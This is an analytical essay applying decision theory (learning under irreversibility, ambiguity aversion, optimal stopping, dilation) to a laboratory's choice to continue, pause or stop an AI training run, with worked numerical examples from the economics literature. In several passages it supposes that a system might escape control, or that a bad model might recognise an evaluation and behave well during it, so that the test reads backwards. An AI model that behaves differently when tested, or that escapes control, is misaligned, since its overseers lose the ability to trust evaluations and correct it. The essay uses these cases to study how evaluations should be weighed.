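Climate policy risks irreversible losses on both sides. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but a country that spends heavily on equipment to cut emissions cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Charles Kolstad modelled both losses in 1996. If people expect to learn more about warming, the first loss is a reason to emit less now, and the second is a reason to invest less in cutting emissions. The first reason applies only if people might later wish they could remove gas from the air. In 1997 Alistair and David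 Ulph also found that the prospect of learning could justify either more or less action now, so the permanence of the gas is not enough to determine which is better.

Continuing a training run and stopping it can both cause irreversible losses. Continuing may produce a system that escapes control or that people come to depend on. Stopping may break up a team that nobody can reassemble, or lose a lead over competitors. It may also delay a medical treatment that the finished system would have helped to develop. Even if another laboratory develops the treatment ten years later, that is too late for those who die in the meantime.

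The example already counts the benefit that the laboratory loses by stopping, but it assumes that a paused run can always resume. Suppose instead that there is a chance ℓ that the pause becomes permanent, because the staff leave or the funding runs out. The pause is then worth

(1 − ℓ) × (80 − 160p) − 5

At 15 percent, pausing is still better than continuing unless ℓ is above 46 percent. At 10 percent, where continuing is more attractive, the limit is only 14 percent. At 40 percent, the alternative to pausing is stopping, and pausing remains worthwhile until ℓ reaches 69 percent. The risk that a pause becomes permanent therefore matters little to someone who would otherwise stop, but it gives someone who would otherwise continue good reason to ask whether the team will still be there.

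A lost lead may be partly recoverable. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power quadruples every year. If the laboratory starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to follow its original path at the original speed. It then reaches each milestone exactly a year late and can use the spare computers for safety research. How much the delay matters depends on what competitors do.

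Gan also distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using the current one. A pause in training prevents the first while it lasts, but the danger from using the current model remains. A laboratory that suspends a training run while its staff keep using the latest checkpoint could therefore still suffer an irreversible loss during the pause.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory running at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If it does safety research first, then follows its original path while using its spare computers for safety, the chance falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on an assumption about how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

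### Evidence that comes only from continuing

Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note distinguishes two ways of learning about a development. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann think that learning about environmental harm is usually more like studying the plants than drilling for oil. They add that even when development is necessary, the need for information supports only as much as it takes to get the answer, which might be one exploratory well rather than a whole oil field.

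Suppose the laboratory's second test will work only after another stage of training. The laboratory does not have to pause, so it avoids losing 5 units, but a bad system has a 10 percent chance of doing its harm during that stage. The test then catches 80 percent of the bad systems that have not yet done harm.

Good systems contribute 80 × (1 − p), since the test clears 80 percent of them. Of the bad systems, 10 percent do harm before the test, and the test misses a fifth of the other 90 percent. That makes 28 percent in all, for a loss of 0.28 × 400 × p. The value of training on and then following the test is therefore

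80 × (1 − p) − 112p = 80 − 192p

| Chance that the system is bad | Pause and test | Train on, then test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +59 | +60.8 |
| 15% | +51 | +51.2 |
| 22.5% | +39 | +36.8 |
| 40% | +11 | +3.2 |

At 15 percent, pausing and continuing to train are worth almost the same. Pausing is better above about 16 percent, and at 40 percent it is worth more than three times as much as continuing, because more of the laboratories that keep training would have a bad system.

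The result also depends on how dangerous the extra stage is. If there is a 15 percent chance that the system is bad, pausing is better when a bad system has more than about a 10 percent chance of doing harm during the stage. If there is a 40 percent chance that the system is bad, the threshold falls to 4 percent. The laboratory therefore needs to estimate the danger of the next stage alone, which may be very different from the danger of the finished system. It could reduce that danger by keeping the model off the internet or shortening the stage.

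All this assumes that the laboratory could run an equally good test during a pause. If the half-trained model does not yet have the abilities that matter, the test might catch only 40 percent of bad systems. With a 15 percent estimated chance that the system is bad, the pause would then be worth 27, and training on would be better unless the stage had about a 60 percent chance of setting off the harm. If the estimated chance of a bad system were 40 percent, the pause would be worse than stopping, which is worth 0, and training on would be worth 3.2. That is a very small advantage for risking a system that is quite likely to be bad, and it disappears if the stage's chance of setting off the harm rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

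### Three models of learning about a technology

Economists have studied the same trade-off for whole technologies, asking how quickly society should adopt one that may prove harmful. Their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

In the model in Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, people learn by waiting. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that a disaster will reveal harmful uses of the new technology, after which some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched. Each year without it is therefore mildly reassuring, and people get that reassurance without using the technology at all. A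 sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if so

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then accelerating. In their example, the initial chance of a disaster ever happening is 20 percent. If one is coming, the expected wait is 20 years, so after 20 years without one the estimate drops to about 8 percent. In a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

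In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Another is that when benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn about a technology's harms only by using it. In its two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to notice any harm before the second. This is a reason to adopt sooner if they can reverse the adoption. With the laboratory's values for each period, +100 without harm and −400 with it, and almost no discounting, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile if the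 chance of harm is below 33 percent, compared with 20 percent if there were no learning.

If adopting a technology is irreversible, being able to learn from using it makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to adopt it. With the same values, a planner who put the chance of harm at 15 percent and expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology fully at once. If the planner could learn by using it, they would adopt it at only about 71 percent of full scale, to limit the damage if harm appeared. At 22 percent, the planner would not adopt it at all if they could not learn, but would start at about 44 percent of full scale if they could. Planners who put the chance of harm well above the break-even point should still not adopt it, because the lasting damage outweighs anything they could learn.

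Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning", and argues that it is less useful when harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory test could show whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but might not show what years of using it would do to students' motivation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose an intermediate form of testing, in which a regulator first decides whether to allow a system to be released immediately or require a limited trial, and then uses any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

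*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. Both the scale and the passage of time provide information, and some side effects may appear only at a large enough scale and after enough time. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble because it bears only part of the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains.

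Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that the regulator adjusts as information arrives. The regulator works out how it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and makes that path the cap. The company can do as it likes below the cap, without taxes or penalties. If a company that likes gambling goes more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a good reason, such as private knowledge of a danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however strongly it likes to gamble.

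| Model | What reveals harm | Can people undo adoption? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Only in some sectors | Start slowly, then accelerate |
| Gans | Use | Considers both cases | If reversible, adopt sooner to learn; if not, try a limited scale when the chance of harm is near break-even |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | Set a cap that changes with the evidence |

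A laboratory in the middle of a run could be in any of these positions. If it wants to know why the current model behaved badly, waiting helps because it gives researchers time to study the checkpoint. If it wants to know what the model will be able to do after twice as much training, it may learn very little by waiting. The speed limit covers both cases, but somebody still has to calculate the cap. To calculate it, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the company start from the same probability that the technology is good, but the laboratory's reviewers cannot agree on that probability.

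## Ambiguity aversion: deciding with a range of probabilities

The laboratory's reviewers put p, the chance that the system is bad, anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. The laboratory can keep the whole range and use a decision rule designed for ranges, instead of making the reviewers agree on one figure. Most such rules build in ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, other things equal.

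The laboratory has three plans to compare. It can continue, stop, or pause for the second test and follow the result.

| | Value if p is 5% | Value if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +75 | −100 |
| Pause and follow the test | +67 | +11 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

An earlier table listed 70 for pausing at 5 percent, because a laboratory that was sure the 5 percent estimate was right would ignore the test. Here nobody knows which estimate is right, so the laboratory needs one plan that covers all of them.

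### Judging each option by its worst case

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility, the rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set of priors. If C is that set, then

MEU(act) = min over P in C of EV(act under P)

Continuing and pausing both get worse as p rises, so their values are lowest at 40 percent. The lowest values are −100 for continuing, +11 for pausing and 0 for stopping, so the laboratory should pause.

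The worst case here is the worst average outcome, not the worst possible outcome. A manager who compared only the worst possible outcomes would stop, however unlikely the losses were, because continuing could lose 400 and pausing could lose 405.

The case for pausing is fairly fragile. At 40 percent, the test is worth 16 before the laboratory subtracts the 5 units that a pause loses. If a pause lost more than 16, the laboratory should stop at once. The reviewer who puts p at 15 percent would accept a loss of up to 31. So the more cautious decision-maker would accept a smaller loss to get evidence, which is perhaps surprising.

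The test's accuracy can be ambiguous too. With p at 40 percent, pausing is better than stopping only if the test catches at least 73 percent of bad systems. Under this rule, a manager who couldn't rule out a lower figure, perhaps because the model might recognise the test, would have to stop.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maxmin from axioms, or conditions on how a person chooses. Four of these are also axioms of expected utility. They require a person to rank any two acts in a consistent order, to have no sudden jumps in preference, never to prefer an act to one that is at least as good in every state, and to prefer at least one act to another.

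The two theories differ in what they require when a coin toss decides between acts. Under expected utility, if you prefer one act to another, you must still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same value in every state. They also add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which tossing a coin to choose between two equally good acts must be at least as good as either one.

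Under maxmin, choosing between two bets at random can be better than either bet alone, as Ellsberg's urn shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A $100 bet on black is worth nothing in the worst case, because there may be no black balls, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which of the two colours to bet on, your chance of winning is one in three whatever the proportion. Under maxmin, the coin toss is therefore worth $33 and each bet alone is worth nothing. Expected utility rules out this preference, because a mixture of two equally good bets cannot be better than both.

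The difference is harder to see in the laboratory's case, because a manager who uses maxmin ranks the three plans exactly as one convinced that p is 40 percent would. The two managers can choose differently when something else can offset a plan's losses. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that costs 20 units and pays 100 if auditors conclude that the system is bad, or would have been if the laboratory had finished it. The contract is worth −20 + 100p, which is −15 at 5 percent and +20 at 40 percent.

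If the laboratory were going to stop, a maxmin manager would refuse the contract, because its worst case is −15. If the laboratory were going to pause, the same manager would buy it, because the pause and the contract together are worth 55 − 60p, which raises the worst case from 11 to 31. Someone with a single probability would give the contract the same value in both situations. The maxmin manager in effect uses a probability of 5 percent when the laboratory is going to stop and 40 percent when it is going to pause.

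### Giving the best case some weight

Few people are so pessimistic that only the worst case matters to them. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of the worst case and the best. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, credit the modern version for sets of priors to a 2004 paper by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who gave it a foundation in axioms. If α is the weight on the worst case, then

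value(act) = α × (lowest EV over C) + (1 − α) × (highest EV over C)

Setting α to 1 gives maxmin, and setting it to 0 gives a pure optimist.

For the laboratory, continuing is worth 75 − 175α and pausing is worth 67 − 56α. Continuing is better than pausing only if α is below about 0.07, so a manager who gives the worst case even a tenth of the weight should pause. If no pause is available, continuing is better than stopping if α is below about 0.43.

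The value of each plan changes in a straight line with p, and none improves as p rises, so a given α has the same effect here as a single estimate between 5 and 40 percent. An α of 0.43 corresponds to 20 percent, the break-even point. The rule is attractive because, unlike maxmin, it separates the evidence, which the range describes, from how the manager feels about it, which α describes.

This rule allows behaviour that both expected utility and maxmin rule out, because it drops the requirement of uncertainty aversion. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth $67 × (1 − α). Someone with α above one half makes the usual choices. Someone with α below one half reverses both choices and prefers the bets with unknown odds. No single set of probabilities fits these reversed choices either.

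### The smooth model

Both rules so far use only the ends of the range. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model, which takes account of everything in between. In the notation used here, the formula that Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, take from them is

value(act) = v⁻¹( Σ μ(P) × v(EV(act under P)) )

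Here μ(P) is the weight the decision-maker gives to each prior, and the curve v describes their attitude to ambiguity. For someone averse to ambiguity, v flattens as it rises, so learning that the true expected value is 50 lower hurts more than learning that it is 50 higher helps. The v⁻¹ at the front converts the answer back into the original units.

The shape of v matters when losses are possible. Mazzon and Tankov list power, logarithmic and exponential curves as common choices, but the first two treat any negative expected value as infinitely bad. With either, the laboratory could never continue while anyone gave weight to a probability of 40 percent. The exponential curve, v(x) = −e^(−γx), does not have this problem, and a larger γ means more ambiguity aversion.

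Suppose the manager gives a weight of 5/7 to the estimate of 5 percent and 2/7 to the estimate of 40 percent. The weighted average is exactly 15 percent, so an ordinary expected-value calculation gives 25 for continuing and 51 for pausing. Let γ be 0.01. Someone with this γ would consider an act whose true expected value is equally likely to be +100 or −100 as bad as a sure loss of 43.

For continuing, the two expected values are 75 and −100. The calculation goes:

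- v(75) = −0.47 and v(−100) = −2.72.
- The weighted average is 5/7 × (−0.47) + 2/7 × (−2.72) = −1.11.
- Converting back gives −ln(1.11)/0.01, or about −11.

The same steps give about +48 for pausing, barely changed from 51 because the two estimates of a pause's value (67 and 11) are fairly close together. The value of continuing falls from +25 to −11, so the laboratory should still pause. If no pause were available, a manager with this γ would stop, whereas one who used the plain average would continue. The switch from continuing to stopping happens when γ is about 0.007.

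As γ approaches zero, the answers approach the ordinary average. As it grows, they approach maxmin's −100 and +11.

Under expected utility, the source of a 15 percent chance that the system is bad doesn't matter. In the smooth model, a laboratory should value continuing at 25 if its 15 percent rests on hundreds of similar runs, but at −11 if it averaged two conflicting opinions. Critics may reply that anyone who can defend weights of 5/7 and 2/7 on those opinions already has a single probability and should use it. Whether they are right depends on whether you think a well-supported 15 percent and a patched-together one deserve the same confidence in a decision that can't be repeated.

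### Several chances to stop

The theory of optimal stopping needs a single average value of going on, and a set of priors gives many. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, worked out how to adapt the theory for someone who uses maxmin. At each date, the person compares the value of stopping with the lowest expected value of waiting:

V(evidence now) = max[value of stopping now, min over P in C of E(V(evidence after the next stage) under P)]

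Working backwards like this is safe only if, for any two priors in the set, the set also contains the prior that follows the first up to some date and the second afterwards.

Riedel gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A process moves up or down twice. You believe the chance of an upward move is the same both times, either one third or two thirds. Waiting until the end gets you 6 if the moves differ and 0 if they match. Stopping after one move gets you 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down.

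After an upward move, the worst case for waiting is that another upward move is likely, which makes waiting worth 2, so you would stop and take 3. After a downward move, the worst case is that an upward move is unlikely, and waiting is again worth 2, which is more than the 1 you would get by stopping. Working backwards from these values gives a worst-case value of 7/3 at the start. But always waiting until the end has an expected value of 8/3 under both priors, because the chance of two different moves is 4/9 either way. If someone offered you 2.5 at the start, you would accept if you worked backwards, although waiting until the end would be worth more under either prior.

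The mistake comes from treating one prior as the worst case after an upward move and the other as the worst case after a downward move, although both cannot be true. The laboratory avoids this mistake in its one-test problem because a maxmin manager who pauses will still want to continue after a clear result and stop after a flag.

Riedel proves that if the set does meet the condition, the person stops exactly when an ordinary expected-value maximiser with one particular worst-case prior would. In one of Riedel's examples, a driver wants to park as close as possible to a destination but doesn't know how often spaces are free. The driver should act as if free spaces were as rare as the evidence allows, and so settle for one sooner.

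### When ambiguity favours going on

In the laboratory's example, greater ambiguity aversion always makes halting look better, because halting is worth exactly 0 and ambiguity can count only against the other plans.

Suppose instead that the finished system, good or bad, would prevent an unrelated disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The best estimate of the chance of that disaster is 1 percent, but the evidence allows anything up to 12 percent. Zero is now the value of stopping if the disaster does not happen. Stopping is worth −10 on the best estimate and −120 in the worst case. Continuing is still worth −12.5 at the midpoint of the reviewers' range and −100 in the worst case.

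A pause would still be the best option if available, with a worst case of about −42. Without one, a manager who relies on the best estimate and the midpoint should stop, while one who uses maxmin should continue. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a reason to avoid whichever option has less certain odds, and that option can be stopping.

Economists have used similar models and reached opposite conclusions about whether ambiguity makes people stop sooner or later. In their work, "stopping" means taking whatever step ends the wait, whether that is launching a project or abandoning one. Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki found that ambiguity makes job seekers accept an offer sooner, but in work published in 2007 they found that it makes companies delay an irreversible investment.

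Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, reconciled the two results. The result depends on whether there is more ambiguity about waiting or about what follows the final step. Someone who accepts a job at a known wage escapes the uncertainty about future offers, while a company that builds a factory commits itself to unpredictable profits.

A small example from Miao and Wang shows the first effect. An investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100, whose value will rise or fall by half in each of the next two periods. Money received a period later is worth a fifth as much. If the value has risen once, to 150, investing immediately would bring in 5. If the chance of another rise is known to be one half, the investor waits, because a second rise would take the value to 225 and the profit to 80, which makes waiting worth 80 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8. If the chance could be one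 half or one quarter, waiting is worth 80 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 4 in the worst case, and the investor takes the 5. The investor moves sooner because the project's value is known at purchase.

The same analysis applies to a company deciding whether to leave an industry. Ambiguity about its future profits is a reason to leave earlier, but ambiguity about what it could earn elsewhere is a reason to stay. The second reason can outweigh the first, even though the value of staying has also fallen.

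Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, prove a general version for cases where the payoff from stopping is known and never negative. The reason is that ambiguity lowers the worst-case value of waiting but does not change the payoff from stopping. If waiting is better with ambiguity, it is therefore also better without it, so ambiguity can only shrink the set of situations in which waiting is better.

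Huang and Yu found an effect in the same direction when they varied the weight on the worst case. They studied an option whose payoff rises as an asset's price falls, with uncertainty about how much the price will fluctuate. Owners who were more averse to ambiguity were more eager to exercise the option. Under their rule, a plan that looks best today may not look best later, so Huang and Yu searched for plans that the owner's future self would have no reason to abandon.

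Mazzon and Tankov applied the smooth model to the owner of a coal-fired power station. The owner does not know which climate policies governments will adopt, and learns about them gradually from signals such as carbon emissions. The owner recovers 30 percent of the original investment when the plant closes. The plant would run for its full 30 years if the owner knew that current policies would last, and would close at once if the owner knew that a sudden and costly transition was coming. An owner who has to learn which future is coming, but is not averse to ambiguity, closes the plant between the second and eighth years in the costly scenario. Ambiguity aversion brings closure forward and reduces the plant's value by a further 10 to 20 percent, though most of the loss in value comes from the uncertainty itself.

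*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* (Izhakian and Yermack, 2014) also provides some evidence from real decisions, in this case when executives exercise the stock options their companies have given them. Volatile share prices made executives hold their options longer, as standard theory predicts, and ambiguity made them exercise earlier. The two effects were of similar size.

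The coal plant resembles the original laboratory example because ending the process has a known value in both cases. A real laboratory would have to check whether halting its own system has a known value. If it knows less about what would happen if it abandoned the system than if it finished it, these models give no general reason to halt.

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

One argument for these rules is that a single probability can be more precise than the evidence supports. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large literature on beliefs that no single prior can express. A reviewer with no basis for choosing 15 percent over 25 could still name a figure if pressed, but the decision to continue or stop would depend on that figure here, and it would be odd to let an arbitrary number settle it.

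The best-known attack is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, which counts a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains it to them without adding new information. Many common errors fail this test. For instance, people sometimes judge an event less likely than a special case of it, and are embarrassed when they see why that is impossible. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass, since many people stand by them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also see what those choices commit them to when decisions come in sequence.

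Their main example uses the colours of Ellsberg's urn. You can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. After deciding whether to buy it, you learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, you choose between winning $100 on red and winning $100 on black. Someone with the usual preferences plans to bet on red if they don't buy the ticket, because red has a known chance. If they do buy it, they plan to bet on black, because they would then win on either black or yellow, which together have a known chance of two thirds.

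But by the time they choose, they know that the ball is not yellow, so the ticket is worthless and the $30 is gone. Someone who carries out the plan therefore bets on black or red depending on whether they have already lost $30. This lets a sunk cost affect their choice, which economics teachers advise against. Someone who drops the plan avoids this but has other problems, such as being willing to refuse free evidence.

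Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that nobody can have all of the following:

- complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity
- choices that depend only on what can still happen
- a guarantee that they will carry out the plan they first thought best

Anyone who wants the first has to give up at least part of one of the others. Siniscalchi shares some of the discomfort about the ticket, and would rather give up the guarantee and have people plan around their own later changes of mind. But he argues that each of the supposedly embarrassing patterns makes sense once you know which condition the person has given up. In his view, a rational person must have consistent rankings and never pick something that is worse in every state. Beyond that, he thinks other people need not share Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment.

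Siniscalchi's reply seems logically sound, but ambiguity aversion still has a drawback that expected utility doesn't. The drawback doesn't affect the laboratory in this case, because the maxmin manager would still follow the plan after either test result. The objection is stronger for a laboratory that expects to make a long series of such decisions.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet on an urn they filled may have fixed the odds, so it is sensible to avoid the unknown colours. People then carry this habit into experiments where nobody is cheating. On this account, ambiguity aversion is a mistake unless you face an opponent who may have fixed the odds.

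In an AI evaluation, suspicion is reasonable if the model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, or if managers choose reviewers who are likely to approve the run, because the odds are then open to manipulation. If the reviewers disagree only because data are scarce, Al-Najjar and Weinstein would tell the laboratory to use its best single estimate.

Mazzon and Tankov raise a more practical objection to maxmin. They accept that worst-case rules may suit catastrophic climate risks, but find them harder to justify for ordinary investments, where people who follow them can miss good opportunities. A finished AI system might bring both large benefits and a catastrophe, so the laboratory can't decide whether to use maxmin just by classifying its problem as one kind or the other.

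### Who chooses the range

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a set of priors from a person's choices, so a wide set may reflect thin evidence or just a cautious temperament. The theorem does not specify which probabilities the laboratory should include, so a laboratory that wants to use the rule has to build the set itself. The obvious way is to take the range of its reviewers' estimates.

Suppose the most worried reviewer had said 60 percent instead of 40. The next table uses the same weights and γ as before. Stopping is worth 0 throughout.

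| Rule | Continue, 5–40% | Pause, 5–40% | Continue, 5–60% | Pause, 5–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −100 | +11 | −200 | −21 |
| Half the weight on the worst case | −12.5 | +39 | −62.5 | +23 |
| Smooth model | −11 | +48 | −90 | +33 |

Under maxmin, the change in one person's opinion is enough to turn a pause into a permanent stop. The other two rules still favour pausing, but by less. With the wider range, stopping is the better choice only if a manager puts more than about 76 percent of the weight on the worst case.

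The low end of the range has no influence on a maxmin laboratory here. If the most confident reviewer moved from 5 percent to 1 percent, or to 30, the worst cases would be the same. The person with the highest estimate effectively makes the decision, which gives anyone who wants the run to stop a reason to exaggerate, and anyone who wants it to continue a reason to keep that person off the panel. Strangely for a rule meant to deal with a lack of information, consulting more people can worsen the worst case but never improve it, because an extra opinion may widen the range but never narrows it.

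The laboratory could drop the highest and lowest estimates, or have outsiders choose the reviewers. Either would make manipulation harder, but dropping the extremes would sometimes discard a lone pessimist's correct estimate. Working out which disagreements affect the decision may be more useful. Pausing beats stopping at probabilities up to about 47 percent, so a maxmin laboratory needs its reviewers to agree only on whether any higher figure is reasonable.

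The laboratory can make that question more concrete by working out what each reviewer believed before the alarm. If the first evaluation was as accurate as the second, a reviewer who is at 47 percent after the alarm must have started at about 18 percent, and one who is at 60 percent must have started at about 27 percent. Before stopping permanently because of the highest estimate, the laboratory can ask the reviewer who gave it why they expected nearly one run in five, or more, to produce a bad system before any alarm.

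## When an ambiguity-averse decision-maker refuses evidence or drops a plan

Reviewers who agree about the system can still disagree about what a test result means. Suppose everyone at the laboratory accepts a 15 percent chance that the system is bad, which makes continuing worth 25, but nobody is sure what a flag from the test means. A manager who uses maxmin, which ranks each option by its lowest expected value, may then pay to avoid seeing a free test result. The usual cause is dilation, in which the range of probabilities for a claim widens whichever result the test gives.

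### How a test can widen the range

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to dilation. Bradley and Steele (2016) give a simple example in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are split between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly one half, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal surplus in the other.

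Now you learn that the coin chose the first urn. That urn could hold from zero to ten black marbles, so the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if the coin had chosen the second urn. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this a "uniform loss of precision" and note that it conflicts with Good's theorem that free evidence is worth having.

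The laboratory's test can have the same effect. If it works as intended, it flags 80 percent of bad systems and 20 percent of good ones. But it may work in reverse, flagging 20 percent of bad systems and 80 percent of good ones. That could happen if bad systems detected the test and behaved well, while good ones didn't detect it and made mistakes. Nobody knows which is true, and this time the test is free.

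| | Chance that the system is bad after a flag | Chance that it is bad after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Test reads correctly | 41% | 4% |
| Test reads backwards | 4% | 41% |

After either test result, the chance that the system is bad ranges from about 4 to 41 percent. At 41 percent, continuing has an expected value of about −107, so a maxmin manager who updates each prior separately will stop whatever the result and get 0. Without the test, the same manager would continue and expect 25, so they would give up as much as 25 to avoid seeing the result.

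### Two separate failures

Before the test, the manager can compare four plans.

| Plan | Value if the test reads correctly | Value if it reads backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continue whatever the result | 25 | 25 |
| Continue only after a clear result | 56 | −31 |
| Continue only after a flag | −31 | 56 |
| Stop whatever the result | 0 | 0 |

The best plan under maxmin is to ignore the test and continue, but once a result arrives, the manager wants to stop. This is dynamic inconsistency, a failure to carry out the plan that was judged best earlier. Negative value of information is a different failure, in which someone expects to do worse with free evidence than without it.

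Which failure occurs depends on whether the manager foresees that the test will change their mind. A manager who doesn't foresee this will accept the test, intending to ignore the result, but will then drop the plan. One who does will pay to avoid the test and carry on as intended, without the information it would have provided.

Good's theorem does not apply to the manager because it assumes a precise prior. The 15 percent is precise, but the manager has no single probability that the test reads correctly. Anyone who had one would avoid the problem. For instance, someone who thought the two readings equally likely would learn nothing from a flag, stay at 15 percent and continue.

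Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by treating the priors as members of a committee. In the laboratory's case, one reviewer is sure that the test reads correctly and another is sure that it reads backwards. Each reviewer thinks the test would raise the value of the decision from 25 to 56 if that reviewer were deciding alone. But both know that the committee acts on its most pessimistic estimate and will stop after either result, so both would rather avoid the test.

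This can go wrong even if the manager knows something about how reliable the test is. The next table shows the results for different ranges of estimates of the chance that the test reads correctly.

| Chance that the test reads correctly | Chance of a bad system after a flag | After a clear result | What the manager does | Lowest expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 4–41% | 4–41% | Stops either way | 0 |
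| 40–60% | 12–18% | 12–18% | Continues either way | 25 |
| 60–100% | 18–41% | 4–12% | Follows the test | 21 |
| 70–100% | 22–41% | 4–10% | Follows the test | 30 |

Dilation does no harm in the second row, because the manager would continue at any probability in the wider range. There is no dilation in the third row, where a flag clearly raises the chance that the system is bad and a clear result lowers it, but the manager still loses about 4 units by seeing the test. The test is worth seeing only if the lowest reasonable estimate of its accuracy is above about 64 percent, or if the highest is below 36 percent, in which case the manager can do the opposite of what it indicates.

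The smooth model, which averages over the priors instead of taking the worst one, doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a manager gives the two readings equal weight and has the same moderate ambiguity aversion as before (γ = 0.01). Continuing is worth 25 before the test but about −15 after either result, so this manager would also pay up to 25 to avoid the test.

### Changing the updating rule or the priors

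One reply is that the manager is updating in the wrong way. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) emphasises that the same set of priors can dilate under one updating rule and not under another. A well-known alternative rule keeps only the priors that made the observed result most likely. Good systems are much more common than bad ones, so a flag is more likely if the test reads backwards (71 percent against 29), and a clear result is more likely if it reads correctly. The manager would therefore conclude that the test reads backwards after a flag and correctly after a clear result. Either way, the chance that the system is bad falls to 4 percent.

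The replacement removes the dilation but creates a worse problem. If every possible result will lower the estimate to 4 percent, the estimate should not have been 15 percent to begin with. A trader could charge the manager 15 today for a ticket that pays 100 if the system is bad, then buy it back for 4 tomorrow whatever the test shows. Bradley and Steele keep the ordinary rule of updating each prior separately, and don't regard dilation as a good reason to abandon it.

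Another reply keeps that rule but restricts the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that someone who uses maxmin at every date is dynamically consistent if and only if they update each prior separately and their set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the test results with any member's conditional probabilities after each result. Riedel needed the same condition to justify working backwards in problems with several chances to stop.

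The laboratory's set of priors isn't rectangular. To make it rectangular, the manager would have to add a prior under which a flag is read as if the test were correct and a clear result as if the test were backwards. Under that prior, the chance that the system is bad is 41 percent after either result, so it must also be 41 percent today. The opposite combination gives 4 percent. Every set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, and here that set widens today's estimate from exactly 15 percent to a range of 4 to 41 percent.

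This fixes both failures. The worst case for continuing is now −107 both before and after the test, so the manager stops at once and has no reason to pay to avoid the result. But the fix gives up the 25 units that the manager was trying to protect and discards the one probability that everyone had agreed on. Oddly, the manager could have kept that probability if nobody had scheduled a test, because whether a set is rectangular depends on what information will arrive and in what order.

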